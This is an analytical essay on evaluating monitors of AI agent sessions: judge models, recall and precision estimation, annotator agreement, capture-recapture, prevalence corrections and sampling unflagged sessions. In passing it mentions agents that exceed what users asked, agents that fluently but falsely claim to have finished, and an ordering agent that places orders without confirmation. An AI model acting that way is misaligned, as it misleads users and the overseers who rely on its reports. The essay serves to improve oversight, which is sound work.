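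The paper also lists 0 out of 100 sessions as a recall, with an upper limit of 3.7%. The 100 include sessions without defects, so this figure is the share of all sessions that the gate flagged. Recall by session would need the number of defective sessions, which the paper doesn't give for this batch. The "one in five" in the title comes from a running estimate of about 18%, pooled over several batches. That estimate does count patterns throughout, but the paper doesn't print the counts behind it.

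A third batch of 160 sessions has no recall figure. Reviewers raised 147 suspected problems in it, and a second reviewer, whose task was to refute them, confirmed 85 and rejected 22. The confirmed problems included 14 new patterns, which bring the total to 30 with the nine in the first row and seven more from the 100 sessions.

### The notes that the gate never read

Zhang and colleagues looked at the judge's raw output for 220 sessions. The gate had passed all of them, but the judge had written a suspected-bug note on 125 (57%). A keyword search sorted the notes by subject:

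| Subject of the note | Notes | Marked as a brand-voice problem | Failed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming an order | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Anything else | 11 | 8 | 0 |

The judge had no criterion for confirmations or carts, so it put nearly all of these problems under brand voice. An engineer who filtered the scores for ordering errors would have found almost none. Even filing the notes correctly would not have changed the gate's result. In an earlier collection of 381 sessions, the gate failed 121, all because the agent returned no response. It passed all 144 sessions in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note about quality.

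The 0% recall therefore describes the whole system, and a perfect judge would not have raised it. For the same reason, the 14% upper limit in the first table means little. The interval treats each defect as a separate chance for the gate to fire, but the gate could react only to defects that caused a crash or violated an assertion.

The paper concludes that the judge notices the problem in most defective sessions, but the 125 notes don't establish this, because nobody checked whether they were right or how many defective sessions had no note. Two other results provide weak and conflicting evidence.

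In a separate sample of 80 sessions, two human annotators flagged 16 between them, or 20%. If defects were equally common in the 220 sessions, about 44 would be defective, and at least 81 of the 125 notes would be false alarms. But *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a companion paper on the same agent, describes a period when a faulty fix stopped the agent from placing confirmed orders in roughly half of sessions. The 105 notes about confirming an order cover 48% of the 220 sessions, about the share an accurate judge would have flagged during that period. The papers don't say whether the 220 sessions come from that period.

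This matters because the obvious fix is to connect the notes to the gate, and the gate would then have failed 57% of the sessions. Depending on which hint is right, that alarm could be useful or could be wrong about two times in three. Human verdicts on the same 220 sessions would show which.

### Defects visible only across turns

Zhang and colleagues arrange the defects by how much of the conversation a reader needs to recognise them. They use words rather than counts to rate how well the judge caught each kind.

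| Defect | What the reader needs | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a statistic | one reply | medium |
| Replies in the wrong language | one reply | medium |
| States a wrong price | one reply and the cart | low |
| Adds an item nobody ordered | several turns | low |
| Orders without confirmation, or ignores a confirmation | several turns | very low |
| Stays in hand-off mode after the customer says "nevermind" | whole session | almost never |
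| Loses track of what "confirm my order" refers to | whole session | almost never |

In an example of the last kind, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, then asks how much caffeine it has and whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally tells the agent to confirm the order, which was proposed three turns earlier. If the agent has since lost the order or changed the price, its last reply can still look fine. In another session, a customer with a full cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm anyway. A reader who doesn't know what is in the cart can't tell whether placing the order is safe.

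The paper attributes the ratings to the judge scoring one reply at a time, which means it can't detect a contradiction between replies. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the notes well, because 105 of the 125 notes are about confirmation problems, which are rated "very low". The ratings may describe which defects were recorded as failures, not which ones the judge detected. The paper is also inconsistent about what the judge scores, describing it as the transcript in one place and only the last reply in another.

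The missing criteria are easier to establish. The judge had no criterion for 15 of the 30 patterns, which concern the state of the cart or conversation, rules such as the one on confirmation, recovery from errors, or safety.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing criteria and showing the judge how the cart and other stored information change between turns, but they haven't tested either proposal. Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026) tested something close to the second proposal in *SAGE*, using recorded service dialogues with planted failures, such as an agent that confirms a booking in Cambridge for a customer who asked for Oxford. Giving GPT-4.1 judges the stored information before and after each turn lowered their F1 by up to 0.09.

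On a set with four types of failure, a system of fixed rules and small language models that checks the same information had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the best GPT-4.1 judge. However, Khoury and colleagues acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because the planted failures violate the same conditions that the rules check.

A short rule may be enough to detect the most common defect in the ordering agent without a judge. The rule would check that when a customer explicitly confirms an order, the log contains a call that places it. According to the companion paper, the company's suite of 238 automated tests had no test for that part of the agent and listed it as uncovered rather than passed. Only human reading caught the faulty fix.

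### How far two readers agreed

Complete reading gives the scorer a label for every session, but readers make mistakes too. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues had two people label the sample of 80 sessions independently. Both used the same written definitions, and neither saw the judge's output or the gate's verdict. Annotator A flagged 15 sessions as defective and annotator B flagged 9, with 8 in common. These counts determine the rest of the table:

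| | B: defect | B: no defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: defect | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| A: no defect | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 9 | 71 | 80 |

They agreed on 8 + 64 = 72 of the 80 sessions, or 90%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected by chance. If A and B had flagged sessions at random, but as often as they actually did, the chance of agreeing on any one session would be

$$p_e = \frac{15}{80}\times\frac{9}{80} + \frac{65}{80}\times\frac{71}{80} \approx 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74$$

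Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.61$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.83.

When defects are rare, two people who mostly answer "no" will agree on most sessions even if they pick their few "yes" answers at random. Chance agreement here is 74%, only 26 points below perfect agreement, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. If A and B had each flagged half of the 80 sessions and still agreed on 72, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

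The effect can be much larger. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53. Nearly all the shared ratings were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. In a second version of the example, the shared ratings were 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same seven disagreements, and kappa was 0.77.

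Some statisticians regard this as a flaw in kappa. Others, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), reply that reliable measurement is hard when nearly all the cases are alike. For scoring a detector, the second view seems closer to the truth, because recall depends entirely on the few "yes" answers, while the 90% agreement comes mostly from the 64 sessions in which neither A nor B saw anything wrong. If A's labels are the ground truth, B has a recall of 8/15, or 53%, and a precision of 8/9, or 89%. If B's labels are the ground truth, A has a recall of 89% and a precision of 53%.

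A and B also labelled each defect as visible in one turn or only across turns. They agreed on all 8 sessions that both had flagged, which gives a kappa of 1.0. Seven of these defects were visible only across turns. The kappa covers only the defects that both people found, which may be the clearest ones.

### Estimating what both readers missed

With the same counts, capture-recapture can estimate how many defective sessions neither annotator noticed. According to Webster and Kemp's *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2013), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count the fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and it works for any search by two or more people.

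B flagged 8 of the 15 sessions that A had flagged, or 53%. If B finds 53% of all defective sessions, B's 9 sessions must be 53% of the total. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ sessions flagged by each annotator and $m$ flagged by both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{15 \times 9}{8} \approx 16.9$$

The annotators flagged 15 + 9 − 8 = 16 different sessions between them, so by this estimate they missed about one. The estimate also implies that A found 89% of the defective sessions and B found 53%. The results of a study with a single reader therefore depend heavily on who that reader is.

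The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small. A found 8 of the 9 sessions that B flagged, and the 95% interval for that share runs from 57% to 98%. At the lower end, the estimated total would be about 26 instead of 17.

The calculation also assumes that the annotators find defects independently, so that a session A flagged is no more likely to be flagged by B than any other defective session. This fails whenever some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose 20 sessions are defective, and each annotator has a 90% chance of noticing the defect in 10 easy ones and a 20% chance in 10 hard ones. On average, the counts would be:

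| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective sessions | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Flagged by A | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Flagged by B | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Flagged by both | 8.1 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Flagged by either | 9.9 | 3.6 | 13.5 |

The formula gives 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14.2. The annotators missed 6.5 defective sessions, but the estimate suggests they missed fewer than one. Most of the overlap is easy cases, which makes both annotators look more thorough than they are. Sessions with a defect that neither could recognise, perhaps because the shared definitions leave it out, don't affect the calculation.

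In the ordering sessions, the hard cases are probably defects that appear only when a reader compares distant turns, so the estimate of 17 is more likely to be too low than too high. Two readers can't test for this, because estimating the dependence between sources requires at least a third source, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three. Software inspection, in which several people search the same document for defects, may need more. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low.

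False alarms push the estimate in the other direction. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* lists among the method's assumptions that the sources contain only true cases. A and B disagreed on eight sessions, and Zhang and colleagues report that seven of these contained a real defect that one annotator had missed. The eighth was a false alarm, but they don't say who raised it. If it was A, the corrected estimate is 14 × 9 / 8, or 15.8. If it was B, the estimate is 15 × 8 / 8, or 15. In either case A and B together flagged 15 defective sessions, so the second estimate implies that they missed none. Anyone using the method on so few sessions should settle the disagreements first.

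### How far the human labels can be trusted

The key result, 0 out of 23, depends on one analyst's labels for 100 sessions, which nobody has independently relabelled. A and B labelled a different sample. The companion paper cites the same batch, so its mention of the result is not a replication.

Errors in the human labels can make the gap between judge and human reader look larger or smaller than it is, although Zhang and colleagues argue that they can only make it look smaller. Defects the analyst missed in the 100 sessions do make it look smaller, since a gate that flagged nothing can't have caught them. But if the analyst recorded something harmless as a defect, it would count as a miss by the gate and make the gap look larger. In the third batch, a second reviewer upheld only 58% of the suspected problems. If the 23 defects held up at the same rate, about 13 would remain, and the upper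 limit for recall would rise from 14% to 23%. The gate's recall in the sample would still be zero, and the way the code works would still explain it.

The recall of 2 out of 9 (22%) is less certain. If the analyst missed other patterns, the judge may have caught a larger or smaller share of those, so the true recall could be higher or lower.

All the sessions also involve one brand and one agent, and were scored by one judge. The program that generated them was designed to favour complicated scenarios, such as strict diets and cancellations, where defects tend to develop over several turns. Real customers probably place more simple orders, so a larger share of defects would be visible in a single reply. The judge might catch more of those, but the gate would still not use its notes.

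## Using a model's verdicts as labels

Few teams can read thousands of sessions in full, so a judge model often supplies the labels. The detector's scores then measure how well it agrees with the judge, and the judge's mistakes can make those scores much lower or higher than the detector's true recall and precision.

### When the mistakes are independent

In an invented set of 10,000 sessions, 500 (5%) are bad. The detector has 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, so it flags 400 bad sessions and 190 good ones, and its true precision is 68%. The judge labels 70% of the bad sessions and 3% of the good ones as bad, which gives 350 + 285 = 635 "bad" labels.

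If the detector and the judge make their mistakes independently, the detector flags 80% of the 350 bad sessions that the judge labelled correctly and 2% of the 285 good sessions that the judge mislabelled as bad, about 286 sessions in all.

| | Judge: bad | Judge: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 286 | 304 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 349 | 9,061 | 9,410 |
| Total | 635 | 9,365 | 10,000 |

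According to these labels, the detector's recall is 286/635, or 45%, and its precision is 286/590, or 48%.

The judge's false alarms cause the drop in recall. The judge labelled 635 sessions bad, but 285 of them are good, and the detector correctly leaves nearly all of those unflagged. Without these false alarms, measured recall would have been 280/350, or 80%, even though the judge missed 150 bad sessions. Those misses mainly reduce precision, because 120 of the detector's 400 hits count as false alarms.

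Even a perfect detector would have a measured recall of 55% and a precision of 70% against this judge's labels. The error in measured recall also depends on prevalence. If half the sessions were bad, the original detector's measured recall with the same judge would be 77%, close to the true 80%. A judge that seems good enough on a balanced test set can therefore be a poor source of labels for production sessions.

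### When the detector and the judge share mistakes

A detector and a judge that use the same model or similar prompts may be wrong about the same sessions. For example, both might accept an agent's fluent but false claim that it has finished, or classify waiting for a build as a loop. Each shared mistake counts as a correct verdict by the detector.

In the most extreme case these error rates allow, the judge misses all 100 bad sessions that the detector misses, plus 50 more. It also mislabels all 190 good sessions that the detector flags, plus 95 more. Both then flag the same 540 sessions as bad.

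| | True value | Independent mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 45% | 85% |
| Precision | 68% | 48% | 92% |

With these labels, the flawed detector would beat the perfect one, which would still score 55% and 70%. A comparison of detectors can therefore favour the one most similar to the judge.

The example shows only how large the effect could be. A detector and a judge that use the same model can still disagree. In the second pass by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 rejected nearly half of its own findings. Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either, because some sessions are hard for any model, such as those where finding the defect requires comparing distant turns.

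Human labels on some sessions can show how much the judge's and the detector's misses overlap. Among the truly bad sessions, the scorer compares the judge's miss rate on those the detector flagged with its miss rate on the rest. If the mistakes were independent, the judge would miss 30% of each group. In the extreme case above, it would miss 12.5% of the flagged sessions and all of the unflagged ones.

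### Correcting the share of bad sessions

Someone who only wants to know how common misbehaviour is can correct the judge's count if the judge's error rates are known. The usual formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity $s$ (its recall) and its specificity $c$, the share of good sessions that it labels good.

If the true prevalence is $\pi$, the judge correctly labels a share $s\pi$ of all sessions as bad and wrongly labels a share $(1-c)(1-\pi)$ as bad. The apparent rate $p$ is the sum:

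$$p = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi) = (s+c-1)\,\pi + (1-c)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

In the invented example, $p$ is 6.35%, $s$ is 0.70 and $c$ is 0.97, so the formula gives 0.0335/0.67, or 5%, which is the true prevalence.

The corrected prevalence can depend heavily on specificity. In their study of the ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues take an apparent rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.20. If specificity is 1.00, the corrected prevalence is 0.10/0.20, or 50%. If specificity is 0.95, it is 0.05/0.15, or 33%. At 0.90 it would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for the 10%. Zhang and colleagues offer their figures only as an illustration, since they did not measure specificity and the sensitivity of 0.20 is a rough recall by pattern, not by session.

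The correction fails for the gate that flagged none of the 100 sessions. Human review found 23 defects, but with $p$ at zero, the numerator is $c - 1$, which is never positive, so the formula can't return a prevalence above zero. If the gate's sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 1, the formula becomes 0/0.

A detector that is known to find some bad sessions puts an upper limit on their true rate even when it flags nothing. With a sensitivity of 0.20 and no flags in 100 sessions, the rule of three puts the flagged share below about 3%, so the true rate is below about 15%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing can't put any limit on the true rate, which is right for their gate because it could not react to most kinds of defect.

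### Why the correction is unstable

The denominator $s + c - 1$ is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels good and bad sessions "bad" equally often. When $J$ is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures. An error of one percentage point in specificity moves the corrected prevalence by roughly $(1-\pi)/J$ points, which is 1.4 points in the invented example but would be 9.5 if $J$ were 0.1. The same error in sensitivity moves it by roughly $\pi/J$ points, which is much less when misbehaviour is rare.

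Specificity is also hard to measure accurately enough. Suppose people label 100 random sessions from the invented set, and the judge has mislabelled 3 of the 95 good ones. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 8.9%. A rate of 1.1% gives a corrected prevalence of 7.6%, while a rate of 8.9% gives a negative one. The estimate of sensitivity would depend on just five bad sessions.

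*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that a corrected rate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one, which epidemiologists already knew. The paper also examines saving labels by measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. In a test on biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. On these questions, a comparison using shared error rates favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

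The same problem would arise with agent sessions, although they are very different from exam answers. Suppose a second agent also misbehaves in 5% of sessions, but its style raises the judge's false-positive rate from 3% to 6%. The judge then labels 9.2% of its sessions bad. Correcting this with the error rates from the first agent gives a prevalence of about 9%, so the second agent would wrongly appear almost twice as bad as the first. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before deciding whether to share the error rates, which uses up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

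### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average without first estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The scorer takes the judge's average over the large set of sessions, then adds the average difference between human and judge on a small random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula equivalent to

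$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(h_j - v_j\right)$$

Here $v$ is the judge's verdict and $h$ is the human label, each coded 1 for bad and 0 for good. The $n$ sessions have only the judge's verdict, while the $m$ sessions in the random sample have both.

Suppose people read 400 sessions in addition to the 10,000 in the invented set, and find 20 bad ones. The judge labels 14 of these 20 as bad, along with 11 good sessions, for a total of 25 "bad" labels. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (20 − 25)/400, or −1.25 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 6.35% on the large set gives an estimate of 5.1%.

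The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 20/400, or 5.0%, so the judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise. The table compares approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from the invented error rates with Chen and colleagues' variance formulas.

| Method | Estimate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | ±2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.1% | ±2.9 |
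| PPI | 5.1% | ±2.1 |
| PPI++ | 5.1% | ±1.7 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge. Plain PPI hardly helps, because the judge misjudges 4.35% of sessions, nearly as many as the 5% that are bad. PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance, here about 0.5, which narrows the margin by about a fifth. Without the judge, people would have to label around 610 sessions instead of 400 to get the same margin.

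### What recent tests of these methods found

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items each, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They also used real votes by people who had compared answers from two chat models. A random tenth of the votes, between 41 and 49 in each comparison, served as the human labels. The average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The standard formula for a proportion, applied to the human labels alone, gives a narrower width of about 0.23 to 0.26. The judges were weak, with a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and adding their verdicts seems not to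 have improved on using the human labels alone.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with a yes/no question: is the failure rate below a chosen limit? They estimate the judge's error rates from human labels, then make the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. They also derive when this test is more likely to recognise a reliable model than a test that uses only the human labels. For a failure rate $\pi$ close to the limit, and a judge with false-positive rate $F = 1 - c$, their condition becomes

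$$(s-F)^2 > \frac{\pi\,s(1-s) + (1-\pi)\,F(1-F)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

The judge in the invented example doesn't meet the condition, since the left side (0.45) is smaller than the right side (0.80). If its false-positive rate were 1% instead of 3%, the left side would be 0.48 and the right side 0.42, and the judge would be worth using. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, PPI usually did better than this test, but they prefer to model the judge's errors explicitly because the error rates help with choosing a judge.

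According to the paper's abstract, the test keeps the risk of approving an unreliable model at the chosen level even in small samples. But the theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the numbers of labelled failures and successes grow. With five failures among 100 labels, this error could be substantial, and by the paper's own account, its approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

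Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They choose the combination that makes the observed labels most likely, but restrict the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate to ranges calculated from the human labels. These ranges rule out implausible error rates when labels are scarce, but introduce some bias if the true rates lie outside them. When failures are rare, a wrong range for the false-positive rate causes the most bias, for the same reason that specificity matters so much in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

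Their stratified version divides the items by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group.

| Paper | Main assumption about the judge | Human labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | none for PPI; fixed error rates for Rogan–Gladen | 20 to 200 in simulations, 41 to 49 on real votes | PPI++ intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI in simulations |
| Feng and colleagues | fixed error rates, better than chance | 100 in the main simulation, with 10,000 judge labels | better detection of reliable models if the judge is good enough; no interval widths |
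| Shen and colleagues | error rates within estimated ranges | varied | mean squared error up to 9% lower, or 30% with stratification; no interval widths |

A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller, and a 9% reduction makes it about 5% smaller. Both reductions are useful, but they don't remove the need for human labels.

All three papers assume that the human labels come from a random sample. None of them uses agent sessions; their data consists of chat preferences, toxic or hateful comments and unsafe answers. The lowest prevalence that Chen and colleagues simulate is 10%, so their simulations don't cover the rare misbehaviour that makes production sessions difficult to score.

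The methods also assume that the human labels are correct. In the ordering-agent sample, the target prevalence for a correction would be 19% or 11%, depending on which of the two annotators supplied the labels.

### From prevalence to recall

A corrected prevalence isn't enough to correct a detector's recall. Suppose the scorer knows that exactly 500 of the 10,000 sessions are bad and that the detector flagged 590. Those 590 could include all of the bad sessions or none of them, so recall could be anything from 0% to 100%. The scorer needs the share of bad sessions among the flagged ones, $\pi_F$, and among the unflagged ones, $\pi_U$. With $N_F$ flagged and $N_U$ unflagged sessions,

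$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_F\,\pi_F}{N_F\,\pi_F + N_U\,\pi_U}$$

One shortcut is to apply the Rogan–Gladen formula separately to the flagged and unflagged sessions, using the judge's overall error rates for both. This works if the judge's mistakes are independent of the detector's. The judge labels 48.4% of the flagged sessions and 3.7% of the unflagged ones as bad, and the formula corrects these to 68% and 1.1%. That gives 400 hits and 100 misses, so the estimated recall is 80%, which matches the true recall.

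But suppose the detector and the judge share a few more mistakes, so that they agree on 337 bad sessions instead of 286. The same calculation then gives a precision of 81% and a recall of 95%. Both figures look plausible, but the true values are still 68% and 80%. Shared mistakes give the judge different error rates on flagged and unflagged sessions, so its overall error rates are wrong for both groups.

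Correcting recall requires human labels on a random sample of flagged sessions and a random sample of unflagged ones. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can then correct the estimated share of misbehaviour in each group separately, without assuming that the mistakes are independent.

But the judge saves little human work on the unflagged sessions. Only about 1% of them are bad, and the judge wrongly labels 3% of the good ones as bad. If the judge's mistakes are independent, plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) would give an interval about 1.75 times as wide as using the human labels alone. PPI++ would give the judge's labels a weight of about 0.2 and make the interval at most 7% narrower than using the human labels alone.

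### Stated confidence is not precision

Some tools prompt the judge to rate its confidence in each finding and let users hide findings below a threshold. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, includes one such failure detector, which uses a language model to look for more than 20 types of failure. Its "high" setting keeps only findings that the model rated at a confidence of at least 0.9. The documentation labels this setting "High precision" but gives no measured precision for it.

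A model's stated confidence of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that nine out of ten such findings are correct. The judge that Naagarajan and Streif tested gave nearly every session the highest possible failure score. If it did the same on a set of sessions where only 5% failed, its precision would be about 5%, even though it would state the same certainty.

A higher confidence threshold can still be useful if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. To estimate precision at a given threshold, a team has to check a random sample of the findings above it, and repeat the check when the agent, the judge or the prevalence of misbehaviour changes.

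## When only the flagged sessions have been reviewed

Many teams have reviewers label only the sessions that the detector flags, because this leaves fewer sessions to read. Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 flagged sessions from its internal data and confirmed 21. These counts give the detector's precision but not its recall.

### 610 alarms at Snowflake

Snowflake's detector, Dangerous Activity Detection, reads a session's messages, tool calls and results in order. It splits long sessions into overlapping parts, sends selected items to a separate stage for a verdict, and combines the findings into one result per session. It looks for users who direct an agent towards an offensive or unauthorised goal, and Snowflake says it is not a general detector of misbehaving agents. But the confirmed cases include some where the agent went beyond what the user asked for. Snowflake doesn't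 say how many of these there are, so the detector's precision for agent misbehaviour alone is unknown.

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision is 21/610, or 3.4%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 5.2%. If all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be 49/610, or 8.0%, which is outside that interval. The unresolved cases therefore add more uncertainty to the precision estimate than sampling error does.

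Most of the false alarms were on legitimate work that looks like an attack, such as permission checks and defensive security reviews. Snowflake found that neither the mechanics of an action nor the model's confidence could replace context, such as whether the user had permission. Logs often lack that information.

Reviewers confirmed one in every 29 sessions they read, or 3.4%. How good that is depends on how common dangerous activity was across all sessions. If one session in 10,000 contained it, a flagged session would be about 340 times as likely to contain it as a session picked at random, but if 3.4% of all sessions did, flagging at random would work equally well. Snowflake doesn't give the total number of sessions or say whether the 610 sessions were all the flagged ones.

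With those two facts, readers could estimate the false-positive rate. If the 610 were all the alarms in 100,000 sessions and dangerous activity was rare, the rate would be about 0.6%. Recall would still be unknown, because the detector could have missed anywhere from zero to several hundred dangerous sessions. Snowflake doesn't present its figures as production accuracy. It explains that the detector selected the sessions, the review criteria were conservative and 26 cases remained unresolved.

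### Recall on reviewed sessions alone

The detector's recall among the 610 reviewed sessions is 100%, because reviewers who read only flagged sessions can't find a miss. Recall is still inflated, though less obviously, when reviewers also read a few unflagged sessions and calculate it from everything they read. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because in their studies the test result influences which patients get a definitive diagnosis.

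*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
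| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The scan detected 50 of the 55 cancers that the biopsies found, which suggests a recall of 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. The corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%. The same correction lowers the false-positive rate from 42% to 9%.

Begg and Greenes described this correction in 1983. It assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked, so that among patients with the same result, those who are checked are otherwise like those who aren't. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that precision needs no correction if this holds. If reviewers instead open the flagged sessions that look most serious, measured precision will probably be too high as well.

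The corrected recall is very sensitive to the number of misses found. In the scan example, it would be 87% if the biopsies had found one cancer in the normal group and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found a real example in a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected recall of 100% with no missed cases among its 435 participants. A single missed case would have reduced the corrected recall to 70%.

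Bias can also arise when reviewers check flagged and unflagged sessions in different ways. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can straighten an injured elbow need an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Most of the others had only a follow-up call after a week or so, but 181 of them had an X-ray too. An analysis based on X-rays alone found that the test was less reliable for ruling out fractures than the study had reported and fell short of the desired 97%. A team makes the same mistake if it reads flagged sessions closely but counts unflagged ones as good whenever nobody complained.

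Verification bias is common even in medicine, where researchers have known about it for decades. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

### A random sample of the unflagged sessions

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a large collection for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They check the search with an elusion test, reading a random sample of the documents the search left out. The law firm Hunton explains in *Don't be afraid of the known unknown* that the elusion rate is the share of relevant documents in this sample. According to a ruling summarised by another firm, Sidley, such samples typically contain 1,000 to 2,400 documents.

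The same test works for agent sessions. In a hypothetical log of 20,000 sessions, a detector flags 400. Reviewers read all 400 and confirm misbehaviour in 120, so precision is 30%. They also read a random 600 of the 19,600 unflagged sessions and find misbehaviour in three.

The elusion rate is 3/600, or 0.5%, which sounds very low. But 0.5% of 19,600 is 98 missed sessions, so the estimated recall is

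$$\frac{120}{120+98} \approx 55\%$$

If the reviewers had calculated recall only on the sessions they read, they would have got 120/123, or 98%.

The estimate of 55% is uncertain because it depends on three sessions. An exact interval for the elusion rate, which is more conservative than the Wilson interval with so few cases, runs from 0.10% to 1.45%. That means between 20 and 285 missed sessions, and a recall between 30% and 86%. The flagged sessions add no sampling error because the reviewers read all of them.

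If the 600 sessions had included no bad ones, the estimated recall would have been 100%. But by the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the unflagged sessions could still have been bad, so recall could have been as low as 55%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the reviewers would have to read nearly 2,000 unflagged sessions without finding a bad one.

The information a sample gives about recall also depends on how much the detector has found. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal search specialists, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. This puts recall between 83% and 99%, a much higher and narrower range than in the agent log, where the sample also contained three misses. The figures imply that the search had found about 4,000 relevant documents, so even several hundred misses would make little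 difference to recall. A low elusion rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of hits.

Small samples can also make recall look too high on average. In an example from Webber (2012), *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. Estimates based on 100 documents the search returned and 100 it didn't average 31%, partly because some samples contain no missed documents and give a recall of 100%. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own searches can therefore get higher estimates by reading fewer documents. If the detector in the agent log missed 98 sessions, a sample of 600 would include none of them about 5% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 61% of the time.

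A confidence interval reduces this incentive, but only if the method suits rare misses. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, the usual 95% interval, based on a normal distribution, contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one real search in 2009, the interval's upper end was 107%. Webber recommends estimating the number of relevant documents in each group with a beta-binomial distribution, which gave intervals that contained the true recall the intended 95% of the time.

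### Reading more sessions near the threshold

If the detector's scores are informative, many of its misses will be just below the threshold. Reviewers can use this by dividing the unflagged sessions into groups by score, called strata, and reading a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Suppose they had divided their 600 readings like this:

| Detector's score | Unflagged sessions | Read | Bad | Estimated misses |
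|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,600 | 300 | 15 | 80 |
| Lower | 18,000 | 300 | 1 | 60 |

Each session read in the high-scoring stratum stands for about five sessions, and each one in the low-scoring stratum stands for 60. With $N_s$ sessions in stratum $s$, of which reviewers read $n_s$ and found $b_s$ bad, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat M = \sum_s N_s\,\frac{b_s}{n_s} = 80 + 60 = 140$$

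This gives a recall of 120/260, or 46%. If the reviewers forgot the weights and treated the 600 sessions as one random sample, they would estimate 523 misses from the 16 bad sessions, and a recall of 19%.

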